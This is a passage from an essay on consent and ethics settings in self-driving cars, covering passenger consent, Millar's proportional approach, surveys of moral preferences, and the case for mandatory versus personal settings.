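These percentages do not transfer directly to a car. A doctor who overrides an alert is an expert following her own plan, while a passenger who taps "approve" is accepting someone else's. The passenger's own safety is also at stake, which might keep her attentive. But she would rarely see any result from her answers, because the risk in each choice is so small that the ride nearly always ends well whatever she says. Having nothing else to do might not help much either, because the number of reminders affected the clinicians' responses and their workload did not.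 Her attention would therefore probably decline over 40 prompts, but how much is unknown. At worst, the manufacturer would have a record of 40 approvals, hardly any of which the passenger had considered.

### Whose consent would be missing

Even a passenger who stays alert and answers every prompt carefully may disagree with the people travelling with her. The Robohub poll on the tunnel problem split 64 to 36, so two respondents picked at random would give the same answer 54 percent of the time, and four would all agree only 18 percent of the time. Families and friends may agree more often than strangers, and everyday choices may divide people less than a choice involving a child's death.

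Passengers could settle a disagreement by voting, but if three outvote a fourth, they accept a risk on his behalf, which consent was supposed to prevent. Requiring unanimity would give each passenger a veto, but the car would still have to do something when they disagree. Whoever programs that default, probably the designer, would then be making the decision. Letting the owner or the person who booked the ride decide is simpler, but it makes the other passengers' consent irrelevant.

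Some passengers cannot give consent. In medicine, a parent usually decides for a young child and is meant to be guided by the child's interests. But a parent in the same car also has her own safety to think about, and a child in a level 4 car may be travelling alone. A sleeping passenger could answer only if the car woke her, and a drunk one might answer without understanding the question. A car that needs no driver is especially useful to these people, and a duty to ask them about each event would take away much of its value.

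Most of the people affected by a self-driving car's decisions are outside the car. Goodall recommends using questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who decide on it. Hansson asks to what extent the people exposed to a risk have decided on it themselves, whether some of them cannot be informed or included, and whether the decision-maker gains from other people's exposure. When a passenger approves a tight pass around a cyclist, she makes the decision and saves time. The cyclist and anyone in an oncoming car bear much of the risk, and the car has no practical way to consult them. Even if it could, traffic would stop if each of them had a veto.

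Asking the passenger could make some people outside the car worse off. Himmelreich cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white pedestrians before they could cross, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. A passenger deciding whether the car should give way would see who was waiting and might show the same bias, which a rule that ignores race would avoid.

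An empty delivery vehicle has no passenger to ask, but it still has to choose how much room to give a cyclist when a car is coming the other way. Its operator could answer from an office, but would bear none of the physical risk. Per-event consent therefore gives no guidance for these vehicles, although they make many of the same choices as cars with people inside.

### Whether only the passenger's own risk needs consent

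A defender of per-event consent could reply that the passenger only has to consent to her own risk. Human drivers don't ask cyclists for permission to overtake, and traffic law protects cyclists regardless. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes similarly turns to the existing social contract between drivers, which traffic laws and the courts have set out, to decide what a car should do when a bicycle suddenly enters its lane. That contract makes it hard to justify avoiding the bicycle by swerving into a driver who is obeying the law.

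The reply answers part of the objection. If driving without a cyclist's consent is acceptable for humans, the lack of consent alone cannot make it unacceptable for a self-driving car. But the reply depends on the passenger being able to decide about her own risk without deciding about anyone else's.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated how a car's behaviour changes with whose risk it minimises. They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision, which combines how likely it is with how bad it would be. An egoistic car minimised only the risk to itself, an altruistic car only the risk to others, and a collective car the average of the two. All three also tried to make progress. The researchers ran 683 traffic scenarios, mostly at T-junctions, with several settings for how well other road users could predict the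 car. In one left turn, the egoistic car went first, while the collective car stopped to let another vehicle pass.

The collective car took on 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk than the egoistic one and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The altruistic car did worst overall because it took so much risk on itself. A passenger who switched from the collective car to the egoistic one would therefore cut her own risk by about 7 or 8 percent and raise everyone else's by between 9 and 29 percent. The exact figures depend on the model, in which road users did not react to the car and the researchers set the uncertainty about movements by hand. Still, a passenger answering a question about her own safety in these scenarios would also have been deciding how much risk other people faced. As in the tunnel, the medical comparison supports a lone passenger's right to accept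 extra risk for a cyclist's sake, but not a right to increase the cyclist's risk.

Limiting consent to the passenger's own risk would also barely reduce the number of prompts. Her risk changes slightly almost every time the car changes speed or moves left or right, so the car would still have to ask her at the crossing, behind the cyclist and at the next junction.

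## Sorting the decisions that need a passenger's input

A designer who cannot ask about every small change in risk needs a way to pick out the few decisions that deserve a question. Millar's Robohub article takes one from hospitals, where doctors and nurses have to get consent only in cases that warrant it and can sometimes assume it. His proportional approach applies the same rule to cars in two stages. The designer first looks for every design choice that settles a moral matter for the user, then weighs how serious each one is against the drawbacks of asking. These include the demands on the passenger's time and attention, the work of building and testing another option, and any delay in putting safer cars on the road.

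Millar gives an example from intensive care in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016). Once a patient agrees to a course of treatment, the nurse decides which drugs to give without asking again, as long as each decision falls within the standard of care. If the course of treatment changes, staff must go back to the patient or her proxy. A passenger could similarly agree to a journey and a manner of driving, and leave the car to make the hundreds of small adjustments that follow. Nursing has a standard of care to mark which decisions need fresh consent, but Millar expects that line to be harder to draw in robotics, because engineers have always had broad authority over their designs.

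### Hard moral cases

Millar most wants to protect decisions in what he calls hard moral cases, an idea he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard case, each option has considerations that don't apply to the others. Each is better in some respects, and there is no truth about which is better overall. In the tunnel, going straight means the horror of killing a child and watching it die, while swerving means the passenger's own death and what it would do to her family.

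A hard case calls for the user's input when it has direct and significant moral implications for her and the established norms of that setting would give her a say. Millar thinks even 99 percent agreement among users would not replace her input.

Designers cannot check whether a moral question has a true answer, and Crisp thinks the tunnel problem does have one. Designers can instead find out whether well-informed people still disagree once they accept the same facts. This test is looser than Chang's, since people also disagree about questions that have answers.

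### The 2016 evaluation tool

Millar's tool is a twelve-section form for engineers, designers, ethicists and policymakers. He filled in a sample for an imaginary care robot, C-bot, and its user Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic recovering at home from a broken pelvis and arm. C-bot brings her drinks until it calculates that she has had too much, and then refuses to bring more.

| Section | What the team writes down | Mia's case |
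|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | What the evaluation is for | Finding features that subject users to problematic paternalism |
| 2. Ethical principles | Relevant parts of a proposed code for human–robot interaction | Emotional needs, transparency, trustworthy design, informed consent |
| 3. Description | What the robot does | Cleans, fetches, helps with medication, checks health |
| 4. User experience | Who the user is, any vulnerability, and what happens | The refused drink |
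| 5. Design features | Which features cause the problem | The program that limits alcohol, tobacco and medicines |
| 6. Designer's interests | Why the designer might limit the user's choice | Legal liability, fear of injury, disapproval of heavy drinking |
| 7. Harms and benefits to the user | Physical and psychological effects, and lost autonomy | Anger, possible withdrawal symptoms and loss of control, against a lower risk of falling |
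| 8. Other stakeholders | Why they might limit the user's choice | Her healthcare team wants her to heal but also to live normally |
| 9. Human relationships | How a person doing this job would treat the user | Nurses accommodate such requests within reason, and caregivers seldom restrict people |
| 10. Design responses | How much information and control the user could have | Four levels, described below |
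| 11. Technical limits | Which responses are impossible | None |
| 12. Acceptable features | The decision and the reasons for it | Mia sets the limit, with or without expert advice |

At the lowest level of control in section 10, designers, experts or policymakers decide what a feature does, and the user gets minimal information about it. At the next level, they still decide but explain the feature to her in detail. At the level above that, she sets the feature herself in consultation with experts. At the top level, she can set or override it alone.

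Millar concludes that Mia should have at least the third level and that the fourth is also acceptable. How much she drinks at home is her own decision, and a visiting nurse would only recommend drinking less. As a safeguard, he allows C-bot to ask her to perform a task as demanding as getting up to fetch a drink, and to refuse to serve her if she fails.

The form has no scoring system. Millar says that its results can vary with local customs, that using it well takes training and experience, and that nobody has yet validated it in a design room. The objection he hears most often is that it is too much work. He answers, in part, that ethicists could develop standard responses to common problems and train designers to apply them, so that the ethicists can focus on the hardest cases. For a carmaker, how to pass cyclists would presumably be a common problem and self-sacrifice a hard one.

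The form needs to change before designers can use it for cars. Section 7 covers harm to the user, and section 8 covers other people's reasons for restricting her. A cyclist's safety could go in section 8, but nothing in the form prompts the team to estimate how much harm the cyclist faces or to ask whether the cyclist accepted it. Millar does suggest counting everyone whose moral situation a device affects as a "moral user", but his examples are Jane's doctors and relatives, who want to help her.

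*EETAS* (Menon, Carta and Foerster, 2022) describes a later process that fills some of this gap. Developers, future users, regulators and members of the public meet to invent situations in which two ethical principles conflict. For each situation, they discuss who would benefit, who would be worse off, and whether the person who benefits has a moral right to that benefit. They also consider whether they would accept a different outcome if users, or the general public, knew about it beforehand. The only trial had fewer than 20 participants, 93 percent of them with a background in design, and they discussed a household robot. The trial was too small to show that the process leads to better designs, but a car designer needs to add its questions about who benefits and who is worse off.

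### Four medical models of consent

Hospitals have several ways of respecting a patient's wishes, and each would work differently in a car.

Express consent is the most familiar kind. A surgeon explains an operation and the patient says yes or no. A car can get express consent by asking the passenger during the trip, but only when she is awake and has time to think.

When a patient arrives unconscious and bleeding, doctors presume she would want treatment and start without asking. Braking for an obstacle rests on a similar presumption about a car's passengers. Presumed consent is reliable only when nearly everyone would agree, and a doctor can no longer rely on it after learning that the patient has refused.

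An ethics setting is the closest thing in a car to an advance directive, in which a person states which treatments she would accept or refuse if she later became unable to say. A directive can fail when someone else controls the device. In Millar's retelling of Jane's story, Jane is dying of pancreatic cancer and asks for her defibrillator to be turned off. Her healthcare team agrees not to restart her heart, but the physician who oversees the device refuses to deactivate it, regarding that as a kind of assisted suicide. A passenger would be in the same position if the manufacturer could override her setting. Directives also go out of date. Someone who told her car to sacrifice her when she lived alone may feel differently with a baby in the back seat.

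Proxy decisions are for patients who can't decide and have left no clear instructions. In a self-driving car, a parent could choose the settings for a child travelling alone, or software could guess what a passenger wants. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) describes Intent2Drive, a system that infers a passenger's state and intentions and adapts the driving to them. Its developers warn that a wrong inference could make the car drive inappropriately in a safety-critical situation, and that their categories of preference are coarse, so the car may suit some passengers better than others. A wrong guess about whether a passenger is in a hurry might delay her by a few minutes, but it would be reckless to guess whether she is willing to die for a stranger.

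### When the choice endangers someone else

All four models, like Millar's reasoning about Mia, assume that the patient bears most of the consequences. He gives little weight to the fear that she will fall, because she could get drunk and fall without C-bot. That reasoning would not apply if she asked the robot to drive her somewhere at a speed that endangered pedestrians, even if her request were sincere.

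Even in medicine, a patient's claim to decide is weaker the more their choice endangers other people. Many countries, for example, allow health authorities to isolate someone with infectious tuberculosis who refuses treatment.

The proportional approach therefore needs two measures of seriousness. A serious effect on the passenger is a reason to ask her, but a serious effect on someone outside the car is a reason to limit what she may choose. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving set a limit of this kind. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, its rules forbid those who create traffic risks to sacrifice people who are not involved. The rules do not make clear whether a passenger counts as creating the risk. If she does, she could not choose to save herself by sacrificing the child.

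A designer can sort these decisions by checking who each option could harm or inconvenience. If the passenger could lose time, comfort or safety, there is a good case for letting her choose. If other people could be harmed or inconvenienced, the designer or the law has to set a limit first.

### Five decisions sorted

The table applies these tests to five decisions. The results are judgements, and a team in another place could defend different ones.

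| Decision | Seriousness | Reasonable disagreement | Who bears the risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | Very high | Almost none | Mainly the pedestrian | Fix it |
| Speed past a school | High | Some, about how much delay is worthwhile | Mainly children | Fix a maximum |
| Passing distance to a cyclist | High for the cyclist | Some, above a safe minimum | The cyclist, and sometimes oncoming traffic | Fix a minimum, offer a setting above it |
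| Route through a residential street | Low per trip, higher in total | Considerable | Residents | Ask on the trip, where through traffic is allowed |
| Self-sacrifice in the tunnel | Highest | Deep | The passenger or the child, depending on the choice | Fix braking for now; perhaps a setting later |

Braking for a pedestrian can be a matter of life and death, but high stakes alone do not justify asking the passenger. Hardly anyone thinks a car should keep its speed towards a person it could avoid by braking. Suryana and colleagues call such emergencies ethically straightforward because everyone benefits when the car avoids the crash. Swerving is more contentious because it can endanger people who were not at risk before.

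Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that braking should be the default in every crash scenario. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral candidate. He points out that the United Nations rules for level 3 motorway systems permit an evasive manoeuvre only under three conditions. The manoeuvre must be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking, must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. None of these conditions depends on the passenger's preferences.

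**Speed past a school.** Driving past a 200 m school frontage at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes about 10 seconds longer. If a child steps out 10 m ahead and the car takes half a second to start braking on a dry road, the slower car stops about 1.5 m short of the child and the faster one hits the child at about 43 km/h. People can disagree about how much delay to accept for a small reduction in risk, but here driving faster saves the passenger time by putting children at greater risk.

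A commenter on the Oxford Uehiro Centre post imagined the same conflict across a whole city. In this scenario, manufacturers find that driving at 80 percent of the speed limit would prevent almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but journeys would take 25 percent longer. Should owners be able to override a restriction to that speed if they stay within the legal limit? The commenter expected most of them to do so, because human drivers already take such risks to save time. That seems a fair prediction, and it is a good reason to fix a maximum speed outside schools, though a passenger could still choose to go more slowly.

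**Passing distance to a cyclist.** Several countries require drivers to leave a cyclist 1.5 m in at least some conditions. A car could treat a distance like that as a fixed minimum and let the passenger ask for more. The setting should make the car wait behind the cyclist until the other lane is clear, so that the extra room isn't taken from oncoming traffic. If the cyclist is doing 20 km/h and the car would otherwise do 40, following the cyclist for 300 m adds 27 seconds to the trip. The passenger can reasonably make this choice because all she gives up is time.

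**Route through a residential street.** Navigation software may find a shortcut that saves three minutes but takes the car past houses where children play outside. One more car makes little difference to the street, and people can reasonably choose either route. The car can also ask minutes before the turning, so the passenger has time to think. She could tell the car to remember her answer for future trips.

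But her answer covers only her own car. If 500 passengers a day accept the shortcut, the residents have a busy road that none of those passengers decided to create. A city council can deal with that by closing the street to through traffic, and the car should then ask passengers only about shortcuts on streets that remain open.

**Self-sacrifice in the tunnel.** Informed people disagree deeply about this decision, which concerns the passenger's own death. It is the only one of the five where the designer has a strong reason to want her view but can't ask for it at the time. The medical model supports giving up her own life but not the child's. A setting could therefore let an adult travelling alone choose the wall, but it could not let her choose to hit the child or sacrifice other people in the car.

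A one-way setting still needs a default for passengers who choose nothing. If the default is to brake in the lane, the child may die, and whoever wrote the default will have made that choice.

Cars also cannot yet carry out a passenger's ethical instructions reliably. Hölzer notes that a car leaving the road may meet loose surfaces and obstacles or roll over, and that current systems cannot reliably tell a person's age. A passenger might instruct her car to sacrifice her to save a child, and it might then kill her to avoid a dog. Until cars can recognise the situation and predict the outcome much better, designers would be promising something they can't deliver, and braking is the more defensible rule. Section 11 of Millar's form has a place for this.

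### How sorting goes wrong

A designer who offers too many trivial choices can wear out the passenger's attention and mislead her. Someone who has adjusted ten comfort options could easily believe that she has also set how the car treats cyclists, when the manufacturer fixed that before she bought the car.

The opposite mistake, which is harder to notice, is to leave a serious decision in a default because it looks like ordinary engineering. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that many design choices matter far more morally than the trolley problem does. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander contrast two cars driving near a lorry and a small car. One, like the car in Google's patent, keeps closer to the small car. The other keeps closer to the lorry, whose driver is better protected, to reduce the risk to other people. The two rides would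 feel almost identical, so a passenger could not tell whose safety the designers had put first.

Manufacturers also have their own motives. Menon and Alexander warn that developers may choose a behaviour to reduce their liability after an accident. Section 6 of Millar's form requires the team to write such motives down. Menon and Alexander propose an ethics assurance case, a structured argument that links an ethical principle to the design decisions meant to carry it out. With it, outsiders can at least see which defaults involve a moral choice.

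Some settings can treat people unequally even though nobody chose that result. Hölzer points out that small people, such as children, are physically harder for sensors to detect. A menu that offered equal treatment for every pedestrian would be inaccurate unless the engineers had measured and reduced that difference.

Lastly, a designer who takes personal choice too literally might allow discriminatory options. A passenger might sincerely prefer to spare men over women, and a form designed mainly to respect the user's autonomy may not exclude that choice. Millar rejects such options, and the German commission prohibits them. A menu can also lead people to express prejudice they otherwise would not. Hölzer discusses an experiment by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, who gave people the option of treating both sides equally in a crash. With that option, the share who preferred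 to save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 percent. A menu that made passengers rank pedestrians by status would therefore record a preference that most of them do not hold.

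## Choosing between personal settings and one setting for every car

A designer who excludes social status from the options still has to decide whether passengers should have personal ethics settings at all. The alternative is a mandatory setting, which the law fixes for every car. Millar's comparison with hospitals is little help here because each owner's setting changes the risk to other people on the road, including other owners.

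### Lin's objections and Millar's reply

In an August 2014 article for Wired, Patrick Lin objected to letting customers adjust their cars' ethics themselves. Big Think's *An Ethics Meter Next to the Odometer?* reported that he thought an ethics dial was a poor way both to move liability off the manufacturer and to hand responsibility to consumers. He does not object to ethical programming itself. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, he writes that some driving decisions are "more than just a mechanical application of traffic laws" and seem to require a sense of ethics.

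A company that sells a car with a "protect me first" option would remain liable even when the customer selects it, because the company wrote the program behind the option and can foresee what sort of person it will hurt. The customer also takes on a burden that ordinary drivers don't have. Few people would say that a driver who swerves into a cyclist in a split-second emergency decided to do it, but a customer who picked a setting three weeks earlier did make a decision, so the harm starts to look premeditated.

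Millar replied in Wired a month later that passengers should have a say, within limits. Manufacturers would not have to sell a program that swerves only to avoid males, for example. Limits remove the worst options and leave customers with fewer to consider. They don't resolve the question of liability, because the manufacturer still writes every remaining option. They also don't help anyone choose between protecting the passenger and minimising total harm, since many decent people would defend either. Accepting limits also means that someone other than the passenger makes part of the decision, so the remaining question is how wide the range of options should be.

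### How free choice could leave everyone worse off

Lin and Millar mostly discussed one customer at a time. In 2017 Gogoll and Müller asked what would happen if everybody chose their own settings, and Bracanović quotes the main steps of their answer. They think personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody acted selfishly.

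Suppose every car has one of two settings. A harm-minimising car does whatever leads to the fewest deaths, even if its own passenger dies. A self-protective car saves its passenger, no matter how much it harms other people. The invented numbers below show one owner's risk of dying in traffic, in yearly deaths per million.

| The owner's setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else protects themselves |
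|---|---|---|
| Harm-minimising | 10 | 17 |
| Self-protective | 8 | 15 |

If everyone else minimises harm, an owner who switches to self-protection cuts her risk from 10 to 8. If everyone else protects themselves, the same switch cuts it from 17 to 15. Economists call self-protection a dominant choice because a self-interested owner would choose it whatever she expected other people to do. But if every owner chooses it, everyone faces a risk of 15 instead of 10, which means 400 extra deaths a year in a country of 80 million people.

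If the risks rise steadily as more owners switch, the table also shows where those deaths come from. Each owner who switches lowers her own risk by 2 in a million but adds a total of 7 in a million to everyone else's. The added risk is spread over so many people that none of them could notice it, and her own switch affects her only by lowering her risk.

Gogoll and Müller's argument holds even if some owners would accept the harm-minimising setting as long as others did too. Once these owners realise that selfish owners are taking advantage of them, they have a reason to switch as well, and eventually nobody will sacrifice themselves for the greater number. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government has to intervene, most simply with an industry standard that requires manufacturers to follow one maxim: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They doubt that carmakers competing around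 the world would agree on such a standard by themselves, especially if their customers disliked it.

The maxim has some odd side effects. A harm-minimising car protects four passengers more readily than one, so people might share rides to be safer. They might even pay strangers to ride along, although Gogoll and Müller think this is highly unlikely.

The table leaves out people who don't own a self-driving car. Pedestrians bear the extra risk from self-protective cars and have no setting to change in response, so they have even more reason than owners to want a common rule.

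### Whether people would choose selfishly

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed US residents about what they want from self-driving cars for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They ran six online studies between June and November 2015 and paid each participant 25 cents. The studies had 1,928 participants in total, according to *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the article.

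| Study | Participants | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Whether sacrificing one passenger is more moral than killing ten pedestrians | 76% said it was |
| 2 | 451 | The same choice with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car that might sacrifice them and a family member | Median likelihood of 19 out of 100, against 50 for a self-protective car |
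| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points among algorithms | A car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should enforce self-sacrifice | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car that the government requires to minimise casualties | Median likelihood of 21, against 59 without the regulation |

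The fourth study is the clearest evidence for Gogoll and Müller's premise, because the same people rated the same car in three ways. They thought it moral and were happy for others to have it, but gave it fewer points as a car to buy. This is what we would expect from people who want everyone else to be in the top row of the table but want to be in the bottom row themselves.

The sixth study found the largest gap in willingness to buy, 59 against 21, but that gap is harder to interpret. Participants were comparing a regulated car with an unregulated one, so some may have disliked government involvement as much as the prospect of being sacrificed. The figures are also ratings of likelihood, not shares of buyers, and nobody had to spend any money. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the answers come from "the very beginning of a new public issue" and may not last. Their participants, recruited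 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, may not be representative of Americans either.

Either one child or the car's one passenger must die in the tunnel problem. In the second study, fewer than a quarter of participants thought that a car should sacrifice its passenger for a single pedestrian. A rule that simply minimises deaths doesn't settle the tunnel problem, since one person dies either way. A legislature that adopted Gogoll and Müller's maxim would still need a tiebreaker, and the surveys don't suggest that people agree on one.

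### Later studies of the same question

In *Autonomous vehicles*, Morita and Managi (2020) found that people in Japan also tend not to want to buy "moral" cars. How much people trusted the technology was a critical factor. According to *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles* (2023), Americans wanted a self-protective car more strongly when they imagined travelling with family than alone, but Japanese respondents did not. Morita and Managi attribute this difference to culture.

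*Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a 2023 online study by Joo and Kim in which participants also approved of harm-minimising algorithms, rating them as more ethical and better for society than selfish ones.

By contrast, *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) reports that people placed in several driving dilemmas showed a "surprisingly high willingness" to sacrifice themselves to save others. However, this describes what people do in a dilemma, and the fourth American study shows that someone can endorse a sacrifice without wanting to buy a car that would make it.

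A published commentary on *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* raised two complaints about the American surveys. The first was that they should have asked people which cars they would want others to buy, but this complaint is weak because the fourth study asked something close to that. The second was that the scenarios were incomplete because participants always imagined being in the car and never on the road in front of it, even though car owners are also pedestrians at times.

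People's willingness to sacrifice a passenger to save pedestrians depends heavily on whose viewpoint they imagine. In the first experiment of *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who imagined being pedestrians were the most willing, and people who imagined being passengers were the least. People in every group became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose. Those who imagined being pedestrians or onlookers agreed on sacrificing the passenger once it would save five or more pedestrians, but some difference between viewpoints remained even at the most extreme numbers.

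*Autonomous Vehicles*, by Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, reports three experiments, with 300 people each, on how people choose when they have both the passenger's and the pedestrians' viewpoints in mind. Some participants read that they were the only passenger in a car about to hit ten pedestrians. Others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians. In the first experiment, everyone divided a budget of £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and a car that would stay on course and kill the pedestrians.

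People who saw themselves only as the passenger gave the swerving car about £20,000 on average and the other car about £30,000. People who might be in either position gave the swerving car about £40,000. A second experiment produced nearly the same split. In the third, some participants imagined a family member beside them. Those who had only the passenger's viewpoint then judged swerving to be less moral than staying on course, but those with both viewpoints still judged it much more moral.

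Martin and colleagues conclude that the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy disappears once they consider both positions. But this probably doesn't remove the prisoner's dilemma. A car owner's setting affects her only when she is inside the car, and when she is on foot she depends on the settings in other people's cars. Participants who might have been any of the eleven people were in effect choosing a rule for all cars, which in the invented table means choosing between 10 and 15. A real buyer controls only her own car's setting, so she chooses between 10 and 8.

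The experiments are better evidence for a common rule than for voluntary restraint. They suggest that people might oppose regulation less if they thought of themselves as pedestrians as well as passengers. However, Martin and colleagues asked about morality, buying and riding, not about the law.

Many buyers may care about neither rule. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues conclude from a choice experiment that consumers put measurable safety and institutional accountability ahead of abstract ethics. Men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver. If most owners never open the settings menu, a harm-minimising default could last a long time. But Gogoll and Müller's argument requires only that enough owners choose selfishly for the others to feel exploited, which the surveys make plausible.

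### How often the settings would matter

The invented table assumes that the choice of setting makes a difference of 5 deaths per million. Fatal dilemmas are rare, so the real difference could be far smaller. If every gap in the table were a hundredth as large, self-protection would still be the dominant choice, but everyone choosing it would cause 4 extra deaths a year in the country of 80 million, instead of 400.

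That matters because, as Bonnefon and colleagues argue, a harm-minimising requirement could put people off self-driving cars, and the deaths from slower adoption could outnumber the lives the requirement saves. Suppose human drivers cause 50 deaths per million a year, and deaths fall in proportion to the share of cars that drive themselves. If every car drove itself, harm-minimising cars would save 40 lives per million and self-protective cars would save 35. The requirement would then do more harm than good if it put off more than one buyer in eight. With the smaller gaps, self-protective cars would save 39.95 lives per million, and the requirement would do more harm than good if it put off more than one buyer in 800.

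In the sixth American study, participants' stated likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell by nearly two-thirds under regulation. Real buyers would probably react less strongly, but even a small reaction could matter.

*Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a working paper from the Munich research network CESifo, uses game theory to model this choice as a trade-off. Minimising harm is best once a crash is unavoidable, but promising to do so makes people less willing to switch to a safer car. *Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that a regulator has to set a rather high level of passenger protection for people to adopt the cars. How high depends partly on how much safer the cars are and how much their users care about other people.

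Gogoll and Müller's argument works better for everyday driving, where cars shift small risks all the time. In the simulation by Tolksdorf and colleagues, as in the table, switching from the collective car to the egoistic one brought the passenger a modest gain and other people a larger loss. The simulation changed only one car at a time, so it can't show how much worse off everyone would be if all cars were egoistic. Buyers would also accept a common rule about gaps and lane position more readily, since few would refuse a car because it keeps ten centimetres further from a cyclist.

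### Whether a rule would hold

A mandatory setting is easier to enforce than most traffic law. A regulator can examine a manufacturer's software and apply one rule to every car that runs it, while police can't inspect a human driver's reflexes. The regulator would also have to check updates and stop owners from installing modified versions.

Writing the rule is harder. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether everyone should count equally regardless of age and whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians. A rule that covered only people in vehicles would protect car owners from one another but would not protect pedestrians. The car also has to predict who will die under each option, and Hölzer doubts that current systems can do this.

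People can exploit a rule that everyone knows. Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, consider people with immoral intentions, and distinguish cars that give priority to outsiders from cars that give priority to the people inside. If every car swerved to save the larger group, three people who wanted to hurt a lone passenger could do so by stepping into the road together. A harm-minimising rule would need an exception for such cases, and the car would have to recognise an attack within a second or two.

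A single mandatory setting also faces political opposition. In the fifth American study, people were more willing to see the law require self-sacrifice from an algorithm than from a human driver, but they still tended to oppose it. In the sixth, even participants who imagined only themselves dying to save ten pedestrians tended to oppose government regulation. A parliament that followed these views might pass no rule, or might require every car to protect its passengers. The second option would also be a mandatory ethics setting, and it would commit everyone to the worse result in the table.

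### Autonomy and the responsibility gap

Some philosophers defend personal settings because they respect autonomy, meaning a person's authority to make decisions of practical importance to her own life. On this view, a customisable car respects its owner's autonomy whether she chooses the fastest route, the lowest emissions or her own survival, and ideally she could change her choice before every trip. Like Millar's medical comparison, this argument supports a right to accept more risk better than a right to pass it on to someone else.

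Their other argument concerns a responsibility gap, which arises when somebody could have prevented a serious harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Imagine a town where thunderstorms are so rare that the authorities reasonably decide not to require lightning rods. Lightning then strikes a building and kills several people. A rod would have saved them, but the builder broke no rule and the authorities acted sensibly on the evidence they had.

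Self-driving cars could produce the same situation. If nobody tells the car what to protect, its behavior in a crash may look random even to its engineers. The programmers met every requirement and the owner had no control, so the victim's family has nobody to hold responsible. An ethics setting narrows this gap in responsibility by giving people specific duties. Bicycle helmets had a similar effect, making manufacturers responsible for the helmets' safety and riders responsible for wearing them. With a personal setting, the manufacturer is responsible for building it properly and the owner for how she sets it.

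Adjustable cars replace a driver's reflex with a setting the owner chose deliberately. This makes the owner look worse after a crash, which is one of the worries about such cars, but it is also an advantage because someone made the decision and can be asked to justify it.

The argument supports having some setting more than it supports a personal one. Under a mandatory setting, the legislators who chose the rule and the manufacturer who implemented it can answer for it, and they are easier to find than the owner of a particular car. Owners are also less clearly responsible, since someone who never changed the default, or did not know what "balanced" would mean on a wet road at night, has hardly made a choice she could defend. Moral responsibility is separate from legal liability, which might fall on a manufacturer or insurer whatever the owner picked.

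### A fixed range with some choice inside it

Philosopher Paul Formosa thinks neither approach is right by itself. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, a 2022 book chapter, he argues for legally required default settings with limited user control. He draws on research into choice architecture, which is how the presentation of options affects what people choose. A well-known finding in that field is that people tend to stick with defaults. Whoever sets the default therefore decides how most cars behave, even if every owner can change it, so Formosa has good reason to want the law to control it.

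Restricting user control also reduces the harm from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the law lets owners move a tenth of the way from the harm-minimising setting to the self-protective one, and the effects scale evenly. If every owner moved as far as possible, deaths would rise from 10 to 10.5 per million, compared with 15 under free choice. Moving would lower each owner's own risk of death by only 0.2 in a million, so many might not bother.

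The range of permitted settings can be wider for protecting other people than for protecting the passenger. If an adult travelling alone wants her car to put her at more risk for other people's sake, nobody else bears the added risk or has a reason to copy her in self-defence. Regulators could let her accept much more risk, while excluding options that rank people by race or sex. Some philosophers, including Bracanović, reject this scheme and its rivals because they object to any car that chooses one life over another.

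A mixed scheme might also ease the adoption problem. If buyers refuse a strictly harm-minimising car, regulators could start with a default that gives passengers somewhat more protection and let generous owners choose a less protective setting. More people would then be in safer cars, but the default would be worse for pedestrians than the ideal one. Pedestrians should have a say in that compromise, and a survey of car buyers would leave many of them out. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) work on representing the preferences of society as a whole. Those preferences would be a fairer starting point for a default.

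Driverless taxis complicate the scheme, because the company and the passenger could each claim to be the user. A company that chose for all its customers would have the same incentive as a private owner to favor passengers, since it could advertise that its cars put them first. The legal range would therefore have to apply to the company too, and customers who wanted a setting more generous to others could ask for it when they booked.

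## Legal limits and the case for no ethics settings

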